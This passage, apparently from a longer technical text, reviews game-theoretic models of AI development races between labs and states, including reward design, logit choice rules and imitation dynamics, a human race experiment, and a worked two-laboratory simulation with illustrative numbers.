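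A single reward function sometimes cannot describe a divided actor. Suppose three equal factions in a government rank the options race, regulate and pause. The first prefers them in that order, the second prefers regulate, then pause, then race, and the third prefers pause, then race, then regulate. A majority favours racing over regulating, regulating over pausing, and pausing over racing. Giving each option a single reward cannot reproduce this cycle. The analyst can instead make each faction a stakeholder, or record in the state which faction is in power and let the reward change with it.

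Members of the public may have no moves, but they still need a reward function so that the run records what happened to them. Their rewards can also affect stakeholders who do have moves, for instance if a government loses votes when people are worse off. The payoffs in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* leave out customers' gains and all losses outside the labs, so the pace that would suit the three labs together may still be too fast or too slow for everyone else.

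No decision-maker bears the full loss from a catastrophe, partly because some of it falls on bystanders. Each lab also ignores the other labs' losses. If three labs have equal stakes, a lab that raises the risk by one percentage point endangers all three stakes but counts only its own.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* measures the consequence as a hurdle: the amount by which one more month of delay must reduce the total hazard before a lab will accept it. For $N$ racing labs, the hurdle is

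$$N\delta+\kappa(N-1)\phi,$$

where $\delta$ is the monthly discount rate, $\kappa$ is how strongly the odds of winning depend on a month's lead, and $\phi$ is the prize's share of the total stakes. Three labs deciding together would accept a month's delay that cut the hazard by 0.25 percent. If each counts only its own loss, the hurdle triples to 0.75 percent, and competition for the prize raises it to 8.3 percent. That last increase depends on the fitted strength of competition, so it is no more certain than the speed the fit assumes.

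### An early model: trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build AI in which each of $n$ teams chooses only its level of safety, $k$, from 0 to 1. Each team's capability is drawn uniformly from 0 to $\mu$, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability $k$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1-e$ if a rival succeeds, where $e$ is the enmity between teams.

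When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, cutting safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of losing is worth $ke$, since the winner expects $k$ and a loser expects $k(1-e)$. The cut also adds $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster in the $1/n$ of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

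$$\frac{ke}{\mu}=\frac1n,\qquad\text{so}\qquad k=\frac{\mu}{en},$$

up to a maximum of 1. Cutting corners stops paying altogether once $\mu\ge en$.

If $\mu$ is 1 and the enmity $e$ is 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, it is 80 percent. If $e$ is 0.5, two teams choose full safety. The outcome depends on what the teams know as well as on their payoffs. If two teams with $e$ at 1 learn their own capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a weak team then knows that it can win only by taking risks.

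When enmity ($e$) is 1, a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. Lowering $e$ makes disaster worse than a rival's victory, so the teams become more careful. Armstrong and colleagues exclude values above 1, which would describe teams that prefer disaster to a rival's victory.

### RAND's model: accelerate or hold back

In the RAND model, two countries choose at the same time between a baseline programme and an accelerated one. The first to reach AGI receives $A$ and the other receives $B$. If either accelerates, both lose $c$, which represents catastrophic risk. Countries that make the same choice have equal chances of finishing first, but a baseline country facing an accelerated rival has a lower chance, $x$.

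Against a baseline rival, accelerating pays if

$$(0.5-x)(A-B)>c.$$

The left side is the gain from better odds of finishing first. With invented values of $A=10$, $B=2$ and $x=0.25$, this gain is 2. If $c$ is 1, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, even though each would get 6 if both held back and only 5 if both raced. If $c$ is 5, a country that accelerates alone gets 3 instead of 6, so mutual restraint is stable. Restraint becomes stable when $c$ reaches 2, well below the value of 8 above which winning a dangerous race is worse than losing a safe one.

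Mutual acceleration also remains stable, however large $c$ becomes. When one country accelerates, both already lose the full $c$, so the other can improve its odds by accelerating at no extra risk. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this could change if two accelerating countries created more danger than one. In the example, it would stop being stable if the second country's acceleration increased that loss by more than 2.

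A repeated version brings the horizon back in. In each round there is a probability $p$ that nobody reaches AGI, in which case both countries collect an interim return. Let $m_0$ be the return to each when both hold back and $m_1$ the return to a lone accelerator. If countries commit to one strategy throughout, restraint is stable when

$$\frac{1-p}{p}\big[(0.5-x)(A-B)-c\big]<m_0-m_1.$$

With $c=1$ and $p=0.5$, holding back must earn 1 more per round than accelerating alone. If AGI is further off and $p$ is 0.9, 0.11 more is enough.

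Countries may also threaten to accelerate forever once a rival accelerates. If AGI is distant, this threat deters rivals when mutual restraint earns each country more per round than mutual acceleration. The payoffs in *Humans Are More Diverse* don't meet this condition, because two Unsafe companies earn 2.0 each per round and two Safe ones earn only 1.0 each.

### Four strategic worlds

Roussel and colleagues ask when self-interest would lead a state to stop developing superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly outperforms people. A state's reward is 1 if it wins the race without a catastrophe, $1-W$ if it loses without one, and $-C$ if a catastrophe happens, where $W$ is the winner's advantage. A state that pauses takes no risk. A state that races has safety level $k=0.85$, so if it wins, it causes a catastrophe 15 percent of the time.

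The frontrunner's chance of winning when both states make the same choice depends on its capability lead $\Delta$ and on technological uncertainty $\sigma$:

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/\sigma}}.$$

Here $e$ is the usual mathematical constant, about 2.718. Racing against a state that pauses multiplies the racer's odds of winning by $e^{b}$, where $b=(1-k)/\sigma$. For a state whose chance is $P$, pausing is the better reply to a rival that pauses if

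$$C\ge\frac{W}{1-k}(1-e^{-b})(1-P)-1,$$

and the better reply to a rival that races if

$$C\ge\frac{kW}{1-k}(e^{b}-1)(1-P)-1.$$

For two equally capable states with $W=1$ and $\sigma=0.1$, these thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. If $C$ is below 1.6, both states race, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between the thresholds, each state matches the other, so both pausing and both racing are stable. They call this Trust. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does, which they call Safe Harmony. The fourth world, Subversion, requires a capability gap. For example, if the frontrunner has an 88 percent chance of winning and $C$ is 2, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

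Roussel and colleagues' payoffs differ from Armstrong and colleagues' only in scale, although Roussel and colleagues say that theirs, unlike the older ones, allow a catastrophe to do more harm than a win does good. Adding $C$ to every payoff and dividing by $1+C$ doesn't change any choice, and turns the payoffs into 1 for a win, $1-W/(1+C)$ for a loss and 0 for a catastrophe. Those are the older payoffs with an enmity of $W/(1+C)$. When $W$ is 1, a $C$ of 9 is the same as an enmity of 0.1. Trust and Subversion must therefore come from other parts of the model, probably the restriction to two levels of safety.

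### Do the chosen rewards decide the result?

Critics can object that the modeller determines the answer by choosing the rewards. A small change can be enough, as an example from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum shows. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a lone racer gets 4 and its rival 0. After arguing that racing is riskier and winning less valuable than its supporters think, they lower the 2 to 1 and the 4 to 3, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. The first change leaves the ranking of outcomes the same, and the second only makes racing alone worth as much as mutual restraint, so racing still never does worse than restraint. For restraint to be the better reply to a racing rival, the payoff for mutual racing would have to fall below 0. They raise that possibility in a footnote, noting that extinction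 may be much worse than a rival's victory.

The strongest disagreement between published models has another cause. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) gives two players preferences similar to those in the RAND model but concludes that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on when they deploy AGI. Suppose the winner takes everything, AGI is worth $Z$, deploying it costs $I$, and it is safe with probability $q$. If it is unsafe, both players lose $D$. The leader expects $qZ-(1-q)D-I$ and the follower expects $-(1-q)D$. The loss cancels because it appears in both, so leading is better than following when $Z>I/q$.

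If $I=1$, $q=0.5$ and $D=10$, the players deploy once AGI is worth 2, although deployment has a positive expected payoff only above 12. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region". Raising $D$ to 100 moves the upper threshold to 102 but leaves the lower one at 2. $D$ cancels out of the lower threshold because of the assumption that if one player waits, the other deploys an equally dangerous system. If waiting meant that nobody deployed, as in Tan's comparison with nuclear deterrence, the players would deploy only above 12 when $D=10$.

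A small difference in beliefs can reverse the effect of $D$. If a player thinks its own system has a 55 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has only a 50 percent chance, its threshold falls from 2 to 0.9. A larger $D$ would lower the threshold further, so the players who fear catastrophe most would deploy soonest.

In all of these models, winning is better than losing and a catastrophe hurts everyone. Only some of them let one actor reduce the danger by holding back while its rival races.

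| Model | Does holding back reduce the risk if the rival races? | Effect of greater danger |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Yes, if the careful team wins | Teams choose more safety |
| Abraham and colleagues | No | Restraint becomes stable, but racing remains stable too |
| Roussel and colleagues | Yes, if the pausing state wins | Restraint becomes stable, then racing stops being stable |
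| Fudenberg and Koh | Yes, until the rival catches up | The same |
| Tan | No | None, unless players think they are safer than their rivals |

In the models where the answer is no, an actor never holds back against a racing rival, however large the catastrophe. Fudenberg and Koh's model uses company profits instead of national advantage, but it produces the same three stages as the model of two equal states. In one of their settings, only racing is stable when the effective hazard is below 0.5, both racing and slowing down are stable between 0.5 and 1, and only slowing down is stable above 1.

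So the objection is partly right. Rewards matter a great deal, but much of the disagreement is about the transition rule, where evidence could help. For example, the answer depends on whether a state that loses the race would still build its own dangerous system, a possibility that Roussel and colleagues leave out.

If the payoffs are uncertain, an analyst can draw them from a distribution along with the other parameters. *On Game-Theoretic Risk Management (Part One)* (2015) develops a related idea, treating a game's payoff as a random variable instead of a fixed number. Suppose an analyst draws $C$ evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.5 to 20 for the two equal states above. Racing is the only stable outcome in 31 percent of draws, both outcomes are stable in 47 percent, and pausing is the only stable outcome in 22 percent. If technological uncertainty doubles to 0.2, these shares become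 11, 28 and 60 percent, although neither state's payoffs have changed.

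## Sampling actions and updating the state

Once the program has worked out what each action is worth to a stakeholder, a scenario model usually draws one at random, with better actions more likely, instead of always picking the best. It does this because real decision-makers don't reliably do what an analyst thinks is best for them. Sometimes they make mistakes. *S Equilibrium* (2023), a paper on behavioural game theory, reports that sizeable departures from the best choice are the rule in experiments. A company may also know something that the analyst doesn't, such as that a training run failed last week, so a sensible decision can look arbitrary from outside. In a divided government, the decision may depend on who wins an argument that month. The analyst may also be wrong about the rewards.

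If the analyst is unsure how a company behaves, the simulation should draw the company's type once at the start of each run, like any other unknown parameter. Suppose a company either always picks Safe or always picks Unsafe, and the analyst thinks the two are equally likely. If the simulation instead redrew the type every month, the chance of 18 Safe months in a row would fall from 50 percent to about 1 in 262,000.

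### The logit rule

The most common way to turn values into probabilities is the logit rule:

$$\pi_i(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\lambda Q_i(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\lambda Q_i(s,b)}}.$$

Here $Q_i(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ to stakeholder $i$, which can include discounted future rewards as well as the present one. The probability of an action is proportional to $\exp(\lambda\times\text{its value})$, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly the stakeholder responds to differences in value.

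*Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (2025) gives the standard derivation of the logit rule. Each action's value gets an independent random error drawn from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), and the stakeholder takes the action with the highest total. The resulting probabilities match the logit rule exactly, and the errors have a standard deviation of about $1.28/\lambda$.

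*Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) brought rules of this kind into game theory. In a quantal response equilibrium, every player chooses in this noisy way and expects the others to do so too. As the errors shrink to zero, the logit version approaches a Nash equilibrium. A scenario model can use the rule without assuming equilibrium, but then needs another assumption about what each stakeholder expects its rivals to do.

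The table applies the rule to the earlier example in which an Unsafe round pays 1.4 more than a Safe one but has a 5 percent chance of ending the company's income for good. The company expects to choose Safe in all later rounds. Each entry is the probability that it picks Unsafe now.

| $\lambda$ | Horizon of 1 round (Unsafe worth 1.4 more) | Horizon of 10 rounds (0.95 more) | Horizon of 100 rounds (3.55 less) |
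|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 94% | 87% | 0.08% |
| Very large | 100% | 100% | 0% |

At $\lambda=0$ the company ignores its own interests, and at a very large $\lambda$ it never makes a mistake. Even rare mistakes matter for catastrophic risk. A patient company with $\lambda=1$ picks Unsafe in only 2.8 percent of rounds, but over a hundred rounds this gives it a 13 percent chance of an accident. If the program always took the best action, the chance would be zero.

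Because $\lambda$ multiplies the values, doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling $\lambda$. An analyst therefore can't take a value of $\lambda$ from an experiment played for a few pounds and apply it to a company with billions at stake. $\lambda$ varies even among experiments. *Epidemic Population Games And Perturbed Best Response Dynamics* (2024) recounts that the logit rule consistently predicted behaviour better than Nash equilibrium in the data McKelvey and Palfrey examined, but that the best value of $\lambda$ varied. The program should therefore draw $\lambda$ at the start of each run, along with the other uncertain parameters.

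A good fit is also weaker evidence for quantal response equilibrium than it seems. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that the general theory can match any pattern of behaviour in any game of simultaneous choices, even under strong restrictions on the errors. Data can contradict the logit version because it specifies the exact distribution of the errors, but there is little evidence on which distribution would suit a government or an AI company.

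The way the analyst lists the options also affects their probabilities. If racing and pausing are equally valuable, each has a probability of 50 percent. If the analyst splits racing into "race by buying chips" and "race by hiring researchers", each as valuable as pausing, the probability of racing rises to 67 percent, although nothing about the company has changed. Drawing in two stages, first whether to race and then how, can bring it back to 50 percent. *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998), which applies the rule to each decision in a sequence, likewise finds that predictions can differ between layouts of a game that standard theory treats as equivalent.

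### Other choice rules

The RAND model of two countries shows how much depends on the choice rule. With the invented values used earlier and a loss of 3 from catastrophic risk, one country's payoffs are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 6 | 1 |
| Accelerate | 5 | 3 |

Each country does best by matching its rival, and both prefer mutual restraint. Suppose they face this choice repeatedly.

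| Choice rule | What the country takes into account | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best reply | The rival's last action | Depends on the starting point and the order of moves |
| Logit reply, $\lambda=1$ | The rival's last action, with errors | Each country accelerates 69 percent of the time |
| Equilibrium play | The rival's whole strategy, correctly predicted | Mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both possible |
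| Imitation | Which strategies have paid off for others | Acceleration tends to spread |
| Reinforcement learning | Its own payoffs in many practice runs | Either, depending on the training |

Equilibrium play requires the most foresight, and the analyst must still choose which equilibrium occurs. That choice can change the outcome, as an example from Fudenberg and Koh shows. A company with a small lead considers slowing down until its rival catches up. If the rival will then slow down too, both stay safe permanently. If the rival will race anyway, slowing down costs the leader about 1.5 percent of the value of its future profits, so it races at once.

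Imitation needs no foresight at all. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model a population of developers who copy successful ones. A developer whose strategy earns $f_A$ compares itself with another whose strategy earns $f_B$, and switches with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(f_B-f_A)}}.$$

This is the logit formula for two options, with $\beta$ in place of $\lambda$, but it compares the past payoffs of strategies rather than the payoffs the developer expects from its own actions.

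In their model, developers who skip safety work move $s$ times as fast, and each has a probability $p$ of a setback that wipes out its gains. Suppose the final prize dwarfs all other income. Measured as a share of the prize per round of Safe work, two Safe developers earn ½ each and two Unsafe ones earn $(1-p)s/2$ each. When the two types meet, the Unsafe developer earns $(1-p)s$ and the Safe one almost nothing. Developers are better off if all are Safe when

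$$\frac12>\frac{(1-p)s}{2},\quad\text{or}\quad p>1-\frac1s.$$

For imitation to favour safety, however, Safe must earn more on average against an even mix of the two types:

$$\frac12+0>(1-p)s+\frac{(1-p)s}{2},\quad\text{or}\quad p>1-\frac1{3s}.$$

With $s=1.5$, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where everyone would gain from safety but imitation spreads the unsafe strategy. The same comparison explains the result for the two countries, since a country gets 5 + 3 by accelerating and only 6 + 1 by holding back. The dilemma zone is wider when there are more competitors.

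In very long races the prize matters less than regular income, and safe strategies take over. Han and colleagues conclude that risk-taking should sometimes be encouraged in such races because it would raise social welfare. But they measure welfare as the developers' average payoff, which leaves out harm to anyone else.

The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that most models of this kind assume a winner-takes-all race, which shared safety work or profit-sharing could prevent. A deeper problem with using these models to study catastrophic risk is that imitators need results to compare. Developers can see how a competitor's careless product launch turned out, but nobody can learn from the average outcome of many races to superintelligence.

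In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts its policy by trial and error to earn more reward. The policy can account for distant consequences if they came up often enough in training. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), drones learned to race entirely in simulation and then raced a five-time Swiss champion. The drones kept the same safety margins whether they were ahead or behind, while competition appeared to make human pilots take more risks. A real developer can't practise on so many disasters, so simulating its decisions with a learned policy may overstate the developer's competence.

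Few published studies compare choice rules in the same environment. In *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems*, Shi, Frantz and colleagues (2025) simulated farmers who share a river in Central Asia. They kept the water, crops and fish the same and changed how the farmers chose, using fixed rules, a language model or game-theoretic methods. The farmers' collective behaviour differed greatly depending on the method.

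### How people chose in a race

The Safe-or-Unsafe race comes from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, an experiment with human players. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 finished. Each player took the role of one company and chose Safe or Unsafe each round. Safe moved the company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. After five rounds, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The prize was 100 units, worth £2. The winner could lose everything in a final draw, with a probability equal to the share of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe times a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. After every round, both players saw each other's choices, earnings, risk and progress.

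The table compares the Unsafe choices from round two onwards with equilibrium play in a simplified game. In that game, a player chooses Safe every round, chooses Unsafe every round, or opens with either one and then copies the opponent.

| Maximum risk | Observed Unsafe choices | Unsafe choices in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 100% |
| 60% | 55.8% | 100% |
| 90% | 56.4% | 0% |

People responded far less to the stakes than equilibrium players would. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect about 7 units each, compared with 59 if both always chose Safe. The researchers also fitted an imitation model, which fit best with a $\beta$ of only 0.01. At that value, a player who sees another strategy earning 50 units more has just a 62 percent probability of adopting it.

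Before collecting data, the researchers predicted less Unsafe play at 90 percent than at 60, and expected players' general taste for risk to affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. They added the 10 percent group later. Its higher rate of Unsafe play was statistically significant in a direct comparison, but not after controlling for nationality and other characteristics. In that group, 69 percent of players were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group.

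The clearest other pattern the researchers found was reciprocity. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. But in a regression that gave each pair its own general level of Unsafe play, the effect was less than half as large as in the comparable main regression and narrowly missed statistical significance.

The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker still. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often if both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, but this was significant in only one of the two full regressions. If a player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates instead suggest that leaders were more likely to choose it again. An analyst could reasonably let developers respond to a rival's last move, but should run the model both with and without a fear of falling behind.

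### What the transition rule must settle

In a fuller version of the loop, actions depend on what each stakeholder can see, and outside events can also change the state. Write $o_t^i$ for what stakeholder $i$ observes at step $t$, and $\varepsilon_t$ for outside shocks such as an election or a chip shortage. One step then becomes

$$o_t^i\sim O_i(\,\cdot\mid s_t),\qquad a_t^i\sim\pi_i(\,\cdot\mid o_t^i),\qquad s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t,\varepsilon_t).$$

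A shock that affects everyone is a common cause, so it needs a single draw and not a separate one for each company.

In the human experiment, players saw everything except the opponent's current choice, but real companies can hide their progress. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), another paper by Fudenberg and Koh, points out that observability can't matter in the older race model of Armstrong and colleagues, because each team makes only one decision.

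Fudenberg and Koh's later model shows what happens when companies can see each other's progress only after a delay. Suppose both have slowed to the pace of safety research, and each threatens to race if the other does. A company that secretly speeds up keeps its head start even after its rival finds out, so a longer delay makes cheating more attractive. The hazard, which is the rate at which disaster strikes while AI is ahead of safety research, works in the opposite direction. With a constant hazard, the growth and discount rates from one of their examples, and a year as the unit of time, the longest delays at which restraint can hold are:

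| Hazard | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Restraint fails at any delay |
| 0.6 | About 1 month |
| 0.75 | About 3 months |
| 0.9 | About 7 months |
| 1 or more | Restraint can hold at any delay |

A delay that is harmless now may become harmful later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models how countries could verify limits on AI, finds that there is less time to respond to a violation after 24 months than at the start, because computing power keeps growing.

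Delays also make the state larger. If a law passes in March and takes effect in September, the state must include the law and the months remaining. Otherwise the program would have to apply the law immediately or not at all.

The transition rule must not allow a return to the earlier state after an irreversible change, such as a catastrophe or a developer publishing a powerful model for anyone to download. The analyst also has to decide whether danger comes from an action or from a condition that persists. In the RAND model, countries create danger by accelerating, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model, AI that is already too advanced for safety research stays dangerous during a pause. If AI advances at full speed for three months while safety research stands still, and safety research then moves at half that speed during a pause, it takes six months to catch up. At a hazard of 0.75 a year,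 the chance of disaster during those six months is 31 percent.

Finally, the run needs end conditions. A known last round can change behaviour because nobody can retaliate afterwards, which is one reason to end a race at random. A time limit also changes the results. In the case with a 7.4 percent monthly risk, stopping after 12 months instead of 18 lowers the share of catastrophes from 75 to 60 percent. The program should therefore record runs that reach the limit without a catastrophe as "no catastrophe yet", not as safe. It should also check for a catastrophe before it checks for a winner, because otherwise it will record a victory and stop even when the winning system causes the catastrophe.

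### The order of moves

In the loop described at the start, everyone acts at once. Governments and companies more often act at different times and react to what others have already done.

This can matter a lot in the two-country example. Suppose A is holding back, B is accelerating, and each chooses the best response to what it sees.

| Order of moves | What happens | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
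| Both at once | A accelerates and B holds back, then they swap again | Exactly one country accelerates at every step |
| A first | A accelerates, so B continues to | Both accelerate permanently |
| B first | B holds back, so A continues to | Both hold back permanently |

The payoffs, the starting state and the choice rule are the same in all three rows.

Random choices weaken the effect but do not remove it. Under the logit rule with $\lambda=1$, each country accelerates 69 percent of the time in the long run, whether they move together or take turns. Their actions match more often when they take turns, so at least one country is accelerating 78 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent when they move together. In the RAND model, one accelerating country is enough to endanger both, so they are in danger less of the time when they take turns, even though each accelerates just as often.

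Huberman and Glance, in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, gave the best-known demonstration that the timing of updates can change a simulation's outcome. They repeated a simulation by Nowak and May in which players on a 99-by-99 grid either cooperate or defect and copy their most successful neighbour. The grid began with one defector in the centre. When all players updated together, cooperators and defectors still formed shifting patterns after 217 generations. When players updated one at a time, everyone was defecting within about a hundred generations. Longer delays in the information players received led to more cooperation.

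Later work found that the effect does not always occur. *Evolutionary game theory* (2009), a review, reports studies that confirmed Nowak and May's conclusions or found the effect only in particular versions of the game. Under one common imitation rule, the order of updating made almost no difference. But *A guided tour of asynchronous cellular automata* (2014) describes a study in which a small change in the share of players who update together sharply altered the level of cooperation. It also criticises the frequent failure to report departures from simultaneous updating.

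If players move one at a time, the analyst must also choose who goes first. *Timing matters* (2010) describes fixed orders, random orders, and orders in which the player with the most to gain acts first. The last may seem natural for a race. In the example, A would gain 2 by accelerating and B would gain only 1 by holding back, so A would move first and both countries would end up accelerating.

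## A worked example with two laboratories

A race with two laboratories and three steps is small enough to check by hand. The model below is invented, and none of its numbers is an estimate of a real danger.

At each step, laboratories A and B choose at the same time whether to move fast or carefully. Each fast move has a probability $d$ of causing a catastrophe, independently of any other move, and a catastrophe ends the run. Careful moves are safe. The program draws $d$ once per run. Its value is 2 percent with probability 0.8 (a mild world) or 10 percent with probability 0.2 (a dangerous world).

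Moving fast is worth $g-20d$ more to a laboratory than moving carefully. Here $g=1$ is the gain from speed, and 20 is the laboratory's own loss from a catastrophe, in the same units. Neither laboratory counts its rival's loss or looks beyond the present step. Both follow the logit rule with $\lambda=2$, so the probability of moving fast is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2(g-20d)}}.$$

The analyst must also decide what the laboratories know about $d$. In one version they know its true value, and in the other they know only its average, 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 percent. Laboratories that know only the average behave as if it were the true value, because the expected loss is proportional to $d$.

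| What the laboratories take $d$ to be | Advantage of moving fast | Probability of moving fast |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.6 | 0.769 |
| 10% | −1.0 | 0.119 |
| 3.6% | 0.28 | 0.636 |

### One run, draw by draw

A run needs random numbers, and *A Million Random Digits with 100,000 Normal Deviates*, from RAND (2001), supplies ones that anyone can look up. RAND's staff generated the original digits in 1947 with an electronic roulette wheel, then combined pairs of digits to reduce small biases. The run below uses the first five-digit groups in the table, read as decimals, and follows the version in which the laboratories know only the average.

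Each step has four numbers set aside, two for the laboratories' choices and two for possible accidents. A laboratory's accident number goes unused if that laboratory moves carefully.

| Step | Number | What it decides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10097 | $d$ is 10% if below 0.2 | Dangerous world |
| 1 | 0.32533 | A moves fast if below 0.636 | Fast |
| 1 | 0.76520 | B moves fast if below 0.636 | Careful |
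| 1 | 0.13586 | A has an accident if below 0.10 | No accident |
| 1 | 0.34673 | B's accident number | Unused |
| 2 | 0.54876 | A moves fast if below 0.636 | Fast |
| 2 | 0.80959 | B moves fast if below 0.636 | Careful |
| 2 | 0.09117 | A has an accident if below 0.10 | Catastrophe |

The run ends at step 2 with a score of 1 on the harm measure. This exact history has a probability of only about 0.1 percent, but about one run in 15 ends as this one does, in a catastrophe in the dangerous world.

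If the laboratories had known that $d$ was 10 percent, each would have moved fast only if its random number was below 0.119. None of the six numbers set aside for their choices is that low (the two for step 3 are 0.74945 and 0.37542), so both laboratories would have moved carefully at every step.

### Exact results

This model doesn't need an ensemble, because a short formula gives the probability of catastrophe. There are six opportunities to move: two laboratories at three steps. At each one, the probability that a laboratory moves fast and causes a catastrophe is $pd$. The probability of getting through all six is $(1-pd)^6$, so

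$$\Pr(\text{catastrophe})=1-(1-pd)^6.$$

In the mild world with $d$ known, for example, $pd$ is 0.769 × 0.02, or about 0.0154, and the formula gives 8.9 percent.

| What the laboratories know | Mild world | Dangerous world | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true $d$ | 8.9% | 6.9% | 8.5% |
| Only the average | 7.4% | 32.6% | 12.4% |

When the laboratories know $d$, catastrophe is less likely in the dangerous world. Each fast move there is five times as likely to cause a catastrophe, but the laboratories make fewer than a sixth as many fast moves. Fudenberg and Koh's model of two companies can produce a starker reversal. In one setting described earlier, companies that start level with safety research race if the hazard is 0.4 a year, which gives a 55 percent chance of disaster within two years. If the hazard is above 1, the model has an equilibrium in which the companies advance only as fast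 as safety research and face no danger.

The same mechanism can make a safety improvement increase the total risk. In the two-laboratory model with $d$ known, the probability of catastrophe peaks at 14.1 percent when $d$ is 5 percent. Research that halved the danger of a fast move from 10 to 5 percent would double the total risk. To bring the total back below 6.9 percent, the research would have to cut $d$ to less than about 1.5 percent. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) call this risk compensation in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. They model states racing to deploy a dangerous technology and find that more reckless deployment can weaken or reverse the benefit of making the technology safer.

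### When seeing the danger doesn't help

The reversal depends on how strongly the laboratories respond to what they know. When $\lambda$ is below about 1.75, catastrophe is again more likely in the dangerous world than in the mild one. At $\lambda=0.5$, the probability of catastrophe is 20.6 percent in the dangerous world, even though the laboratories know $d$, and 6.7 percent in the mild world.

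People may respond only weakly to increases in risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, though only a few pounds were at stake.

The results also depend on how the reward is defined. The two-laboratory model assumes that a careful laboratory reduces its own risk of catastrophe whatever its rival does. If each laboratory instead believes, like the players in Tan's model, that the danger will be the same whether it holds back or not, the expected loss cancels out of the comparison and only $g$ remains. Each laboratory then moves fast with probability 0.881 in either world. The probability of catastrophe is 10.1 percent in the mild world and 42.5 percent in the dangerous one, or 16.6 percent overall. Telling the laboratories the true $d$ does not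 change these probabilities.

Tan proposes private liability as a remedy, which would have to reach the combined loss to both players, or twice one player's loss. In the original two-laboratory model, charging each laboratory 40 for a catastrophe instead of 20 lowers the overall probability from 12.4 to 6.0 percent when they know only the average $d$. This is a larger reduction than telling them the true $d$ achieves. Tan concedes that enforcement is a problem after an existential catastrophe but maintains that liability would still deter, which is hard to believe if a company knows that nobody will be left to collect.

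### A fifth of the starts, half of the risk

When the laboratories know only the average, the dangerous world contributes 0.2 × 32.6, or 6.5 percentage points, to the total risk of 12.4%. More than half of the risk therefore comes from a fifth of the starts. Not knowing $d$ makes the laboratories slightly more cautious in the mild world, which lowers the risk there by 1.5 percentage points, but it raises the risk in the dangerous world by nearly 26 percentage points.

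An analyst who reported only the overall figure of 12.4 percent would leave out this split, which is the most useful result. Most of the benefit of better information would come from recognising the dangerous world, even though only one run in five takes place there.

The laboratories can't learn about the danger from experience soon enough to reduce the risk. The calculation above assumes that they never revise their beliefs. Suppose instead that they observe each other's moves and update by Bayes' rule, treating each fast move without an accident as evidence that the world is mild. After two such moves, they would lower the probability of the dangerous world from 20 to 17 percent and become slightly more likely to move fast. The overall probability of catastrophe would rise from 12.4 to 12.6 percent. Their reasoning would be correct, but in the dangerous world it would make them more confident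 that the world is mild.

Experiments on climate cooperation offer a partial parallel. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), players in groups of six each received $40. In each of ten rounds, they could pay $0, $2 or $4 into a shared account. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, everyone lost 90 percent of their remaining money.

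When groups knew that the threshold was $120, nine out of ten paid enough. Of the groups that knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, three out of ten reached $120, the average of the possible thresholds.

Two further sets of groups began with the same wide range and received an unexpected warning halfway through. Four groups out of ten reached $120 when the warning narrowed the range to between $84 and $156, and seven did when it narrowed the range to between $108 and $132. With so few groups, neither improvement over the earlier three was statistically significant.

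These players were unsure at what point disaster would begin, while the laboratories are unsure how likely each fast move is to cause a disaster. The results are still evidence against treating information as something that actors either have or lack, because a vague warning may achieve little.

### Adding feedback

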